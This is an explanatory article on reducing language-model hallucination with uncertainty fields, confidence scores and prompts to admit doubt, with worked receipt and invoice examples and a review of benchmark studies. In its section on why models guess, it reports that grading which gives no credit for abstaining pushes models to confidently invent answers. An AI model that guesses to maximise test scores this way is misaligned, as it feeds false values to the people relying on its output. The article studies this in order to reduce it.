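# Uncertainty fields and prompts to admit uncertainty as remedies for AI hallucination

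## What does it mean for a model to state its uncertainty?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment. The result is usually fluent, whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a fluent claim that is false or that the relevant image, document or facts do not support. Some remedies, such as retraining the model, are expensive. Developers also have two cheaper ones. An uncertainty field is a named slot in the output where the model reports its confidence, a missing value or a reason for doubt. A stated-uncertainty prompt instructs the model to say when it is unsure instead of guessing.

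Take an expense system that reads photographs of receipts (an invented one, though the failure is real). A passenger photographs a taxi receipt with an unsteady hand. The company's name and the date are legible and the total is a grey smear. The system sends the photograph to a model, asks for three values, and gets this back:

```
{"vendor": "Harbour Taxi", "date": "2026-03-14", "total": 23.50}
```

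The photograph shows the date and does not show the total, yet both values look the same in the output. An accountant has no reason to look twice at 23.50, which is a perfectly ordinary taxi fare. With an uncertainty field the output might be:

```
{"vendor": "Harbour Taxi", "date": "2026-03-14", "total": 23.50,
 "total_confidence": 0.35, "total_problem": "digits blurred"}
```

The unsupported total is still there, now with a warning beside it. Suppose the developer instead instructs the model to return an empty value for anything it cannot read:

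```
{"vendor": "Harbour Taxi", "date": "2026-03-14", "total": null}
```

This output no longer contains the invented figure. Both outputs show what the developer hopes for, but neither is guaranteed. The model produces the 0.35 the same way it produces the 23.50, by predicting text, and could as easily have written 0.95. It can also fail to follow the instruction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a plain-text example in which a leading open-source model was told to give a researcher's birthday only if it knew the date, and gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

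Vision models have failed on real documents much as in the taxi example. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on identity cards, receipts and other documents with blurred or covered text, and showed one model reporting values that the image does not contain. They want the model to transcribe only the legible letters. If something covers the "t" and "i" of "Beautiful" and half hides the "e", the model should keep the "e", which a person could still make out, and leave a space for the unreadable letters. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, notes that models rely on language patterns, which helps on clean scans but can mislead them on badly degraded ones. Anthropic warned in its documentation that its Claude models may hallucinate on low-quality, rotated or very small images.

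### The parts of the system

The receipt outputs above are structured output, which is text in a fixed format with named slots, in this case JSON. Software can pick out the value of "total" without interpreting a sentence. *Robustness of Structured Data Extraction from Perspectively Distorted Documents* (2025) used this kind of format to read receipts, with null for any value the model could not extract. For one receipt, the model returned a total of 77.83 and nulls for the payment and the change. A stated-uncertainty prompt usually sits in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places ahead of the user's messages.

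Ordinary text models, vision-language models (which take images as well as text) and reasoning models (which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering) can all fill in an uncertainty field, but the uncertainty may have different origins. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), separates uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the model learned from uncertainty that comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A birthday the model can't recall is an example of the first kind, and a question with two possible readings is an example of the second. One argument for including a reason in the field is that a user who sees only 0.35 can't tell which kind of uncertainty it reflects, or whether a sharper photograph would help.

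### Where a confidence figure comes from

The 0.35 on the taxi receipt is stated confidence, meaning that the model wrote it in its output. Researchers often call this verbalized confidence. It can be a number or a label such as "low", and the model can write it along with the answer or in reply to a follow-up question. Collecting it requires no access to the model's internals, so it is the natural choice for an uncertainty field. But *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) points out that reading it as a probability assumes the model can inspect its own state accurately and put the result on a sensible scale.

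Token confidence measures a model's uncertainty without asking the model to report it. A token is the fragment of text that a model writes in one step, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) calculates token confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Suppose the model writes 23.50 as three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.99 and 0.4. Their product is 0.198, and its cube root, 0.58, is the token confidence. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long.

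Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, object that token probabilities describe uncertainty about wording. A model may be sure of a fact but spread its probability over a dozen ways of phrasing it, so each phrasing looks unlikely. One way to avoid this problem is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of the token "True". Another is to use the token probabilities of the model's stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a version in which the model reports confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, each standing for a band one tenth wide. The software then averages the midpoints of the bands, weighted by the model's probabilities for the ten digits. If the model puts 0.6 on the digit 8 and 0.4 on the digit 5, the result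 is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.73, whereas the written digit alone would have given 0.85. All such methods need access to token probabilities, which not every provider gives.

The last method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. If five readings of the taxi receipt give 23.50 three times, 28.50 once and 23.90 once, the sampling agreement for 23.50 is 3/5, or 0.6. This takes five calls instead of one, and it assumes, as Matta and colleagues spell out, that the spread of the model's answers matches the uncertainty it ought to have. That assumption can fail badly on documents. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, had two vision-language models read invoices and advertising order forms five times each. Overall, sampling agreement was no better than a single stated confidence at separating right values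 from wrong ones. They explain that many reading errors repeat. For example, a model that misreads a smudged 3 as an 8 on every attempt gets a perfect agreement score for the wrong value.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence figure, however it is produced, can be good in two ways that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

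Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A reports a confidence of 0.9 for every answer. Model B reports 0.8 for five answers, four of which are right, and 0.4 for the other five, two of which are right.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. Model A has a single band, with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so its ECE is 0.30. Model B has two. In the upper one it reports 0.8 and gets 4/5 right, and in the lower one it reports 0.4 and gets 2/5 right. Both gaps are zero, and so is the ECE. (Ten answers keep the arithmetic short. With so few, a real test would tell little, because chance alone moves the accuracy of each band.)

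The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability a model states for each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

- Model A: six right answers cost (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each and four wrong ones cost 0.9² = 0.81 each. The sum is 3.30, and the score 0.33.
- Model B: at 0.8, four right answers cost 0.04 each and one wrong answer costs 0.64. At 0.4, two right answers cost 0.36 each and three wrong ones cost 0.16 each. The sum is 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.72 + 0.48 = 2.00, and the score 0.20.

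The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins, and a tie counts as half a win (*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, 2026). Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. For Model A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5, no better than chance. For Model B, pairing the four right answers at 0.8 with the three wrong ones at 0.4 gives 12 wins, and pairing the two right answers at 0.4 with the wrong one at 0.8 gives 2 losses. The other 10 pairs are ties and count as 5 wins, so its AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

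Now add Model C, which also gets six right and reports 0.6 every time.

| Model | Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.8 on five, 0.4 on five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Model C has a perfect ECE but is useless for finding errors, since its four wrong answers have the same confidence figure as its six right ones. Matta and colleagues prove that any model gets a perfect ECE if it reports its own average accuracy on every answer, because all the answers then fall into one band, where confidence equals accuracy. A developer could turn Model A into Model C by subtracting 0.3 from every figure, without looking at any of the answers, but no such adjustment would turn Model A into Model B.

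The Brier score does distinguish Model B from Model C, because it reflects both calibration and resolution. A decomposition named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy splits the score exactly into parts. All three models start from 0.24, the score for stating 60% confidence in every answer when 60% are right (0.6 × 0.4). Miscalibration raises the score, by 0.3² = 0.09 for Model A. Resolution, the average squared distance between each band's accuracy and the overall accuracy, lowers it. Both of Model B's bands are 0.2 away from 0.6, which subtracts 0.2² = 0.04. Models A and C have no resolution.

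Real models show a similar pattern. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for sampling agreement, and found no statistically reliable difference among the signals it tested. But sampling agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. That ratio is rough because the pooled figures do not cover the same questions for each signal, but a reader who saw only the ECEs would have missed the difference.

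ECE also depends on the questions used in the test, so a published score may not hold for someone who adds an uncertainty field and asks different questions. If Model C is given a batch of crumpled receipts and gets three of ten right while still reporting 0.6, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30, although the model has not changed.

AUROC is also an incomplete measure, because it depends only on the order of the confidence figures. If Model B divided all its figures by ten and reported 0.08 and 0.04, its AUROC would still be 0.71, but its ECE would rise to 0.54. A confidence figure can also have a good AUROC without depending on the answer given. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a figure based only on how hard each question was reached an AUROC of 0.83 with a perfect ECE. Similarly, a model that reported low confidence on every blurred receipt could score well and still be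 unable to tell which reading of a given receipt was wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination should come first. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls AUROC, a measure of discrimination, less interpretable and less useful for deployment because it does not measure whether the numbers are accurate as probabilities. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, put discrimination first. The right priority depends largely on the use. Someone weighing the cost of a wrong payment against the cost of a manual check needs the 0.35 to mean 35%. For catching hallucinations, Yona and colleagues seem to have the better case. Given enough answers of known correctness, a developer can rescale a badly scaled figure afterwards, but rescaling cannot fix a figure that does not separate errors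 from right answers.

### Fewer false statements, or less harm from them

The null on the taxi receipt removes a false statement, whereas the 0.35 is meant to limit the damage from a statement that stays in place.

Returning a null or writing "I don't know" is abstention, and it reduces coverage, the share of questions that the model answers. Suppose a developer makes Model B abstain whenever its confidence is below 0.5. It then answers five of the ten questions, four of them correctly. False statements fall from four to one, but coverage falls to 50% and two right answers are lost. Alternatively, the developer could keep all ten answers and show the confidence figures. All four false statements would remain, but a reviewer who checked only the five answers marked 0.4 would find three of them, at the expense of time spent checking two right answers. Neither approach works with Models A and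 C, because any cut-off would include all of a model's answers or none of them.

Yona and colleagues call the loss of right answers through abstention a "utility tax". They simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions and had an AUROC of 0.71, close to Model B's. Reducing its error rate to 5% by abstention meant discarding 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. They conclude that models should often answer and express their doubt instead of answering flatly or abstaining.

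Yona and colleagues also redefine a hallucination as a *confident* error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge no longer counts as one. This definition has some merit, because a flagged guess misleads less than a flat assertion. But it also means that a developer could cut the hallucination rate by adding hedges without changing the number of false totals in the accounts. Under the wider definition, which counts any false or unsupported claim, the 23.50 is a hallucination with or without the 0.35 beside it. The benefit of the 0.35 then lies in helping people or software catch errors. If the expense system has no rule for low-confidence values and no employee reads them, it still pays out the 23.50.

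### Origins

Work on models that put their confidence into words, and on models that judge their own answers, took its present form in 2022. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, to follow each answer to an arithmetic problem with a confidence such as "61%" or "medium". They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labeled with the share of problems of its type that GPT-3 got right. On new kinds of problem with several correct answers ("name any prime number below 208"), the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), compared with 0.37 for token confidence and 0.34 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, the stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as a constant guess, while token confidence did better at 0.104.

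Two months later Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed models their own answers and asked whether each was true or false. The probability the models gave to "True" was reasonably well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples. Without examples it was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether their answer would be right. After training on trivia alone, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a test of completing passages of text. A smaller experiment added something close to an uncertainty field by replacing the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, including when the prompt contained twenty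 worked examples.

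## How are uncertainty fields built, and how does software use them?

A developer who wants structured output writes a schema, which lists the slots in the output, the type of value each slot may hold and which slots the model must fill. Uncertainty fields are extra slots in that list. Suppose a model reads a scanned garage invoice. A coffee stain hides one digit of the total, a stamp covers the due date, and the page has no order number at all. A generous schema would allow this output (with some empty slots left out to save space):

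```
{
  "total": {
    "quote": "TOTAL 1,2?0.00",
    "region": [612, 874, 790, 902],
    "doubt": "third digit is 3 or 8",
    "value": 1280.00,
    "status": "read",
    "confidence": 0.55
  },
  "due_date": {
    "region": [598, 120, 781, 149],
    "doubt": "covered by a stamp",
    "value": null,
    "status": "unreadable"
  },
  "order_number": {
    "value": null,
    "status": "not_present"
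  }
}
```

Every slot adds to the length and cost of the output, so a developer has to decide which ones are worth having.

### The slots

The simplest uncertainty field is a nullable one, which accepts either a value, such as a date, or null. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, distinguishes a filled field, an explicit null and a field that is absent from the output. A model that supplies a due date when the right answer is null puts false information into the accounts, which is usually harder to notice than the omission of a due date printed on the page.

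A null doesn't show why a value is missing, though. The due date and the order number above are both null, but only the due date needs a better scan. The status slot records the reason for each null. It also clarifies what the confidence figure refers to, because 0.9 beside a null with no status could mean that the page almost certainly has no order number or that the number is almost certainly illegible.

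A confidence score can cover each field or the whole output. In a test by Goh and Mueller (2026), *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted personal details into 56 fields. It got 97.9% of the fields right but only 46.0% of the documents entirely right. If errors were independent, about 30% of the documents would be entirely right, so the errors cluster in some documents. A reviewer who learns only that a document probably contains an error still has to search all 56 fields.

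Software can calculate a document score from the field scores, but an ordinary average hides errors. In one of Goh and Mueller's examples, the four fields of an invoice score 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98. The average is 0.54, although two of the fields are plainly wrong. The harmonic mean, which the lowest scores dominate, is 0.10.

When an extracted value comes with a quote from its source, software can search the document's text for the quote and flag the value if the quote isn't there. When the value comes with an image region, a human reviewer can check that part of the page instead of all of it. But the region can be wrong when the value is right, or right when the value is wrong. *VERDICT* (P M, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates two probabilities for each field, one for the value and one for the region. Its system takes a finished extraction and has a small vision-language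 model draw a box around the source of each value. Before special training, the model placed 42% of the boxes correctly on ordinary business documents and 2% on an unfamiliar set of printed forms. Training raised these figures to 85% and 59%. Searching the page's machine-read text for the value did better on the printed forms, at 69%, but that method fails when the extractor has reformatted the value.

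A free-text reason for doubt is most useful when a reviewer can check it. In *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs*, Goh and Mueller (2025) show an invoice date of 31 February with a score of 0.03 and the explanation that the date is invalid. A reason such as "image quality may affect accuracy" would not help a reviewer because it could apply to any invoice.

Slot names can matter too. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that changing the slot names while keeping the output's structure the same changed accuracy on math problems, and that the direction of the change varied between models. The experiments measured reasoning, not stated confidence, but a developer who renames "confidence" to "probability_correct" has reason to retest the field.

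### When a required slot has no empty option

Many providers enforce a schema with constrained decoding. Before the model picks each token, the software assigns zero probability to any token that would break the schema and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

Suppose the garage invoice also has a smudged payment stamp, and the schema requires a payment status of "paid" or "unpaid". Without the constraint, the model would give null a probability of 0.90, "paid" 0.08 and "unpaid" 0.02. The schema rules out null, so "paid" rises to 0.80 and "unpaid" to 0.20. The output will probably contain "paid", and it will not show that null was the most likely answer before the constraint was applied.

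*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested the effect of required slots by asking models questions that have no answer. One set of questions asked how people had reacted to social media posts, given counts of likes and replies but no reply text. Thirteen models answered in three formats: prose, JSON in which every slot accepted null or "insufficient evidence", and JSON with required slots and no empty option. Any definite claim about the reaction counted as invented. The table gives the share of trials with an invented reaction for six of the models.

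| Model | Prose | JSON with an empty option | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The effect of the format is clearest in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which almost never invented a reaction when it was allowed to abstain and always invented one when it wasn't. It did the same on support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. Anthropic's Opus and Haiku have low figures in the last column mainly because they wrote prose instead of filling in the form, which avoids a false entry but breaks software that requires JSON.

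Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. The evidence for this is strong for GPT-5.5 but weaker for the other models. Nine of the thirteen models invented a reaction in at least 82% of trials even when answering in prose, so the schema had little room to increase that rate.

Adding an empty option is easy, but it works only if the model uses it. GPT-5.5 and Opus did, while the nine open-weight models (those anyone can download) still invented a reaction in 60% to 100% of trials. Usman then ran five of the open-weight models under constrained decoding, with the empty option available. In 203 trials, they never used it in the three slots that described the reaction. They were able to select it, since they did so twelve times in a fourth slot, about how controversial the post was.

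The type of slot also mattered. On the support tickets, GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's sentiment from a fixed list, and it invented one in all 20 trials. It never invented a customer quote, because that slot took free text and the model could write "no quote available". This is better than a fabricated quote, but software that doesn't check for the phrase will store it as the customer's words.

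A prompt may not make up for a bad schema. Usman added a system instruction that forbade inferring sentiment. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction had cut invented reactions in prose from 39% to 4%. With required slots, it made no difference for four of six models, though each had only ten trials. Phi-4, one of the two exceptions, went from inventing a reaction every time to returning nulls.

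On the tickets, Opus wrote a small JSON object of its own, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. A developer can provide the same option with a schema that accepts either the full record or a short, machine-readable refusal.

Sometimes the developer tells the model to enter filler. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of structured output from images, uses a prompt that specifies what to enter in a required field when the model cannot extract the value. The filler is usually "#" for text and the first option for a fixed list of choices. Someone reading the data later can spot a "#" but cannot tell a first option entered as filler from a real answer.

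### Valid output with wrong values

Constrained decoding guarantees only the shape of an output, so the values in it can still be wrong. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues tested 21 models on questions about text passages, scanned pages and meetings. They checked whether each output followed its schema and whether each value exactly matched the reference answer. The best model on text, GLM-4.7, followed the schema in 97.2% of cases and got 83.0% of the values right. The best model on images, Gemma 4 31B, followed the schema in 99.5% of cases but got only 67.2% of the values right. GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.97% of cases on text, but fewer than half of its outputs had every value right.

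The models received the "images" as text that other software had already extracted, so 67.2% doesn't measure how well a model reads images. The strict scoring gave no credit for "United States" where the reference was "American", or for the right items in the wrong order. An output that broke the schema scored zero on all its values, which explains most of the gap on images between GLM-4.7, at 57.5%, and Gemma. GLM-4.7 followed the schema only 84.9% of the time there, and dividing 57.5 by 84.9 gives about 68% for its valid outputs, the same as Gemma's. Singh and colleagues also switched off reasoning where they could, and one of the 21 models was their own.

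So not every wrong value was a hallucination, but some clearly were. In one meeting, the participants gave the age of a product's target market as 15 to 35, and a model wrote "25 to 35", an error that no schema can catch.

Stricter enforcement hardly helps with such errors. When Singh and colleagues had providers enforce the schema for three models on the meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested models that take orders, found that enforcement changed how often four models got the meaning of an order right by −1.7 to +4.3 points. It recommends that a separate program check the content before software carries out a transaction, even if the output is valid. For the garage invoice, such a program could add up the line items and compare the sum with the total.

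### Confidence before or after the answer

A model writes its output from beginning to end, so a confidence figure can reflect only what comes before it. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that a figure placed before the answer therefore measures the probability that the model will get the question right, while a figure placed after the answer measures the probability that this particular answer is right.

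Suppose the model reads the stained total correctly in six attempts out of ten. A confidence field placed before the value should contain 0.6 whichever reading follows. A field placed after the value can be more accurate because the model can check the reading it just wrote. If it wrote 1280.00 but the line items add up to 1230.00, it can report 0.1.

Two of the model versions that Finlay and colleagues trained come close to directly testing where the estimate should go. Both learned to report the share of attempts at a question that succeed, one before reasoning and answering and the other afterwards. In the larger model, the early estimate had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than chance, and the late estimate had 0.79. In the smaller model, the values were 0.68 and 0.79. Yet the early estimate had a slightly better ECE in both models, so a developer who checked only calibration would have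 chosen the wrong position.

Without such training, the advantage of asking afterwards is smaller and less consistent. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked seven models for their confidence before and after they answered questions on facts, logic and math. On math, AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.50 to 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But on logic, Sonnet's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70, although its ECE improved. For the open-weight models, most gains in AUROC were between 0.02 and 0.08.

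Kale used separate prompts for the two figures, and Finlay and colleagues used specially trained models. Neither study tested different positions for a confidence field within an ordinary model's JSON output, which is the choice most developers face. Even so, the results and the logic both favor putting confidence after the value. In a single JSON output, this order requires no extra text because the model has to write the value anyway.

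It is less clear whether the quote and the reason for doubt should come before the value. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) had vision-language models explain either before or after answering. The order affected one model, LLaVA, much more than another. Explaining first made the outputs harder for software to parse and led to more outright abstentions. The paper counts abstentions among the parsing problems, so it doesn't show whether the extra ones were justified. If they were, a developer who wants more nulls would have a reason to put the evidence first, as in the garage invoice above.

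### Three sources for the number

The 0.55 beside the garage total could come from the model's own text, from token probabilities or from repeated runs. Token probabilities need more care in JSON than in prose, because brackets, quotation marks and slot names are almost certain once the schema is fixed, and including them in an average hides doubt about the values. If 39 tokens in a 40-token output have a probability of 0.99 and the stained digit has 0.55, the average is 0.98. A Python library called *llm-structured-confidence* matches tokens to the exact characters of each value and discards the rest. If the total takes up four tokens, including the stained digit, their average is 0.88 and their minimum is 0.55.

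Constrained decoding can also distort these figures. In the smudged-stamp example, software that reads the rescaled probabilities would report 0.80 for "paid", although the model had given that answer a probability of 0.08. Goh and Mueller could not get token probabilities for GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Box, a company that stores and manages business documents, has a service called Box Extract that runs the same request several times, takes the most frequent value for each field and bases the confidence score on that frequency. Identical runs would agree even when the value was wrong, so Box lists ways to vary them, such as a higher temperature (a setting that makes the model's choices more random), a reworded prompt, or a request that shuffles the fields or includes only some of them. Developers receive a number such as 0.875 and can add a label of low, medium or high. Box describes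 the scores as calibrated, but still recommends that customers test any threshold on their own documents. This is sensible because Jin and colleagues found that models often repeat the same misreading. Rewording the prompt may prevent some of that repetition, but it can't fix a flaw in the document itself, such as a coffee stain over the text.

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) compared the three sources on the same invoices. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, extracted the values, and 71 of the 267 values in the test were wrong.

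| Source of the number | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Token probabilities | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Agreement between five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 |

Agreement did best on both measures, but it takes five calls instead of one. With so few wrong values, the differences in AUROC may be due to chance. Agreement between five runs is also a coarse measure, since no score can fall between 0.8 (four runs agree) and 1.0 (all five agree).

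All three sources did poorly compared with a classifier that Kumar trained on 1,072 values of known correctness. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.880 using only token statistics from two differently prompted readings of each invoice. It reached 0.896 using only signals from optical character recognition (OCR), ordinary software that reads printed characters and gives a confidence score for each word. It reached 0.928 using everything, including whether the two readings agreed. Most of the improvement seems to come from the labeled examples, since token statistics did nearly as well as OCR signals after training. Kumar stresses the OCR signals, which have the advantage of reflecting scan quality directly.

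One of the paper's main results can't be right. Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy on the values that remain after the least confident 20% go to human review. But only 73.4% of all the values were correct, so even if every value sent to review were wrong, accuracy on the rest would be about 92%.

### Can a score find the wrong field?

Goh and Mueller of Cleanlab ran the largest comparison of scores for individual fields, which includes a method the company sells. They collected outputs from five OpenAI and Google models on four sets of text documents and data tables, then had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, check the outputs.

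In the simplest method, the checking model scored every field in one call. Another method used a separate call for each field. Cleanlab's method makes five parallel calls with different instructions. Some calls score the whole document, and some score each field. Others list suspicious fields, and the software then assigns 0.1 to each listed field and 0.9 to the rest. Each field's final score is an average.

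Cleanlab's method had the highest AUROC for finding wrong fields, ahead of separate calls, with the single call last. It again led on every dataset for finding documents with at least one error, while the usefulness of token probabilities varied widely between models. In a blog post, Cleanlab reports "25% greater precision/recall" for its method. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong outputs that get flagged.

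Cleanlab designed the method, prepared the datasets and chose the checking model, so its first-place result needs independent confirmation. The ranking of the two rival methods is easier to trust, because Cleanlab had little to gain from it. That ranking is also more useful for designing a schema. Scoring all the fields in one call was the weakest method, and it is the closest of these methods to putting a confidence slot beside every value. Goh and Mueller suggest that a model judging many fields at once devotes too little processing to each. But making a separate call for every field becomes slow and expensive on long forms, and one of Cleanlab's customers ran into its provider's usage limits on documents with more than 50 fields.

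### When to accept a value without review

Once every value has a confidence score, software can accept the values above a cutoff and send the rest to a person. The right cutoff depends on how much an undetected error costs compared with human review. Suppose that review costs $1 per value and catches every error, and that an undetected error costs $20. Accepting a value that has probability *p* of being right costs $20 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is less than the cost of review only when *p* is above 0.95.

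More generally, the cutoff is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of review to the cost of an error. It falls if reviewers make mistakes, because review is then worth less. If reviewers miss 30% of errors, the cutoff in this example would be about 0.93.

The rule treats the confidence figure as a true probability. A value marked 0.97 clears the cutoff, and accepting it should cost 20 × 0.03 = 0.60, which is 0.40 less than review. Suppose, though, that values marked 0.97 are right only 85% of the time. Each accepted value then costs 20 × 0.15 = 3 on average, three times the cost of review. For a thousand such values, the developer expects to pay 600 but actually pays about 3,000, while reviewing them all without a confidence field would have cost 1,000.

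P M and colleagues had a similar problem when they moved their system to new kinds of documents. They accepted values with a confidence of at least 0.90, which is the right cutoff if an error costs ten times as much as a review. On documents like those in the training data, 94.5% of the accepted values were right, so errors would cost an average of 0.55 times the price of a review per accepted value. On one unfamiliar set of forms, only 81.9% were right, which raises that average to 1.81, so reviewing those values would have been cheaper. On another unfamiliar set, 97.7% of the accepted values were right, but the system accepted only 16% of the fields and left the rest for people to review.

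A payment usually depends on several fields being right. If the supplier, the account number and the total each have a 0.97 chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.91, which is below the 0.95 cutoff that each field passes on its own. P M and colleagues suggest accepting a document only if every field that matters passes the cutoffs for both its value and its region, though they did not test this.

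They also found that a modest amount of labeling helps on new documents. After they labeled about 120 fields from each of two unfamiliar sets and continued training on them, the AUROC of the confidence in image regions rose from 0.64 to 0.91 on one set and from 0.68 to 0.83 on the other. Checking a strict cutoff also requires labels. To be 95% sure that fewer than one accepted value in twenty is wrong, a developer must check 59 randomly chosen accepted values and find no errors.

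## Does telling a model to admit uncertainty reduce hallucination?

Telling a model to admit uncertainty usually reduces the number of false answers, but it can also remove right ones. The loss ranges from almost none of the right answers to almost all of them, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three co-authors, explains why a model might need an instruction to admit uncertainty. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. It can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it has to memorize them one by one, and many appear only once. The paper shows that a model will make errors on such facts even if every document is accurate. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model will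 probably get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later stages of training could teach the model to write "I don't know" in these cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers care about reward guessing instead. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while an abstention earns zero. Even a birthday picked at random is right about once in 365 tries. The best strategy is thus to guess every time, and a developer who tunes a model for high scores will tend to get one that guesses.

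OpenAI's blog post *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses two of the company's models to illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, ranks above gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy. It answered almost every question, and its share of right answers was 2 percentage points higher, but its share of wrong answers was 49 points higher. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

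The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so the table can't prove that grading caused the difference in their results. The table also suggests that developers can resist the incentive to reward guessing, since OpenAI released a model that abstains on half of a test even though abstaining earns no credit in most rankings.

### Putting a price on a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state a confidence target, *t*, in the prompt. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

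This penalty makes *t* the break-even point. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an average score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying it by 1 − *t*, which is positive, gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. So answering is better only when *p* is greater than *t*.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula.) For *t* = 0.9, it is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right. At *t* = 0.75, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer. At *t* = 0.9, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so it should abstain. At *t* = 0, there is no penalty, which is how most benchmarks work now.

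The earlier rule for sending extracted values to a human reviewer is the same as this one, but with gains and losses in dollars. Accepting a right value saved $1 and accepting a wrong one lost a net $19. A penalty of 19 corresponds to the cutoff used there, *t* = 0.95.

A model that followed the rule would abstain more as the target rose, and more than 90% of its answers would be right at a target of 0.9. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. A tester can check for it by changing the target and counting errors, without asking the model for a confidence figure.

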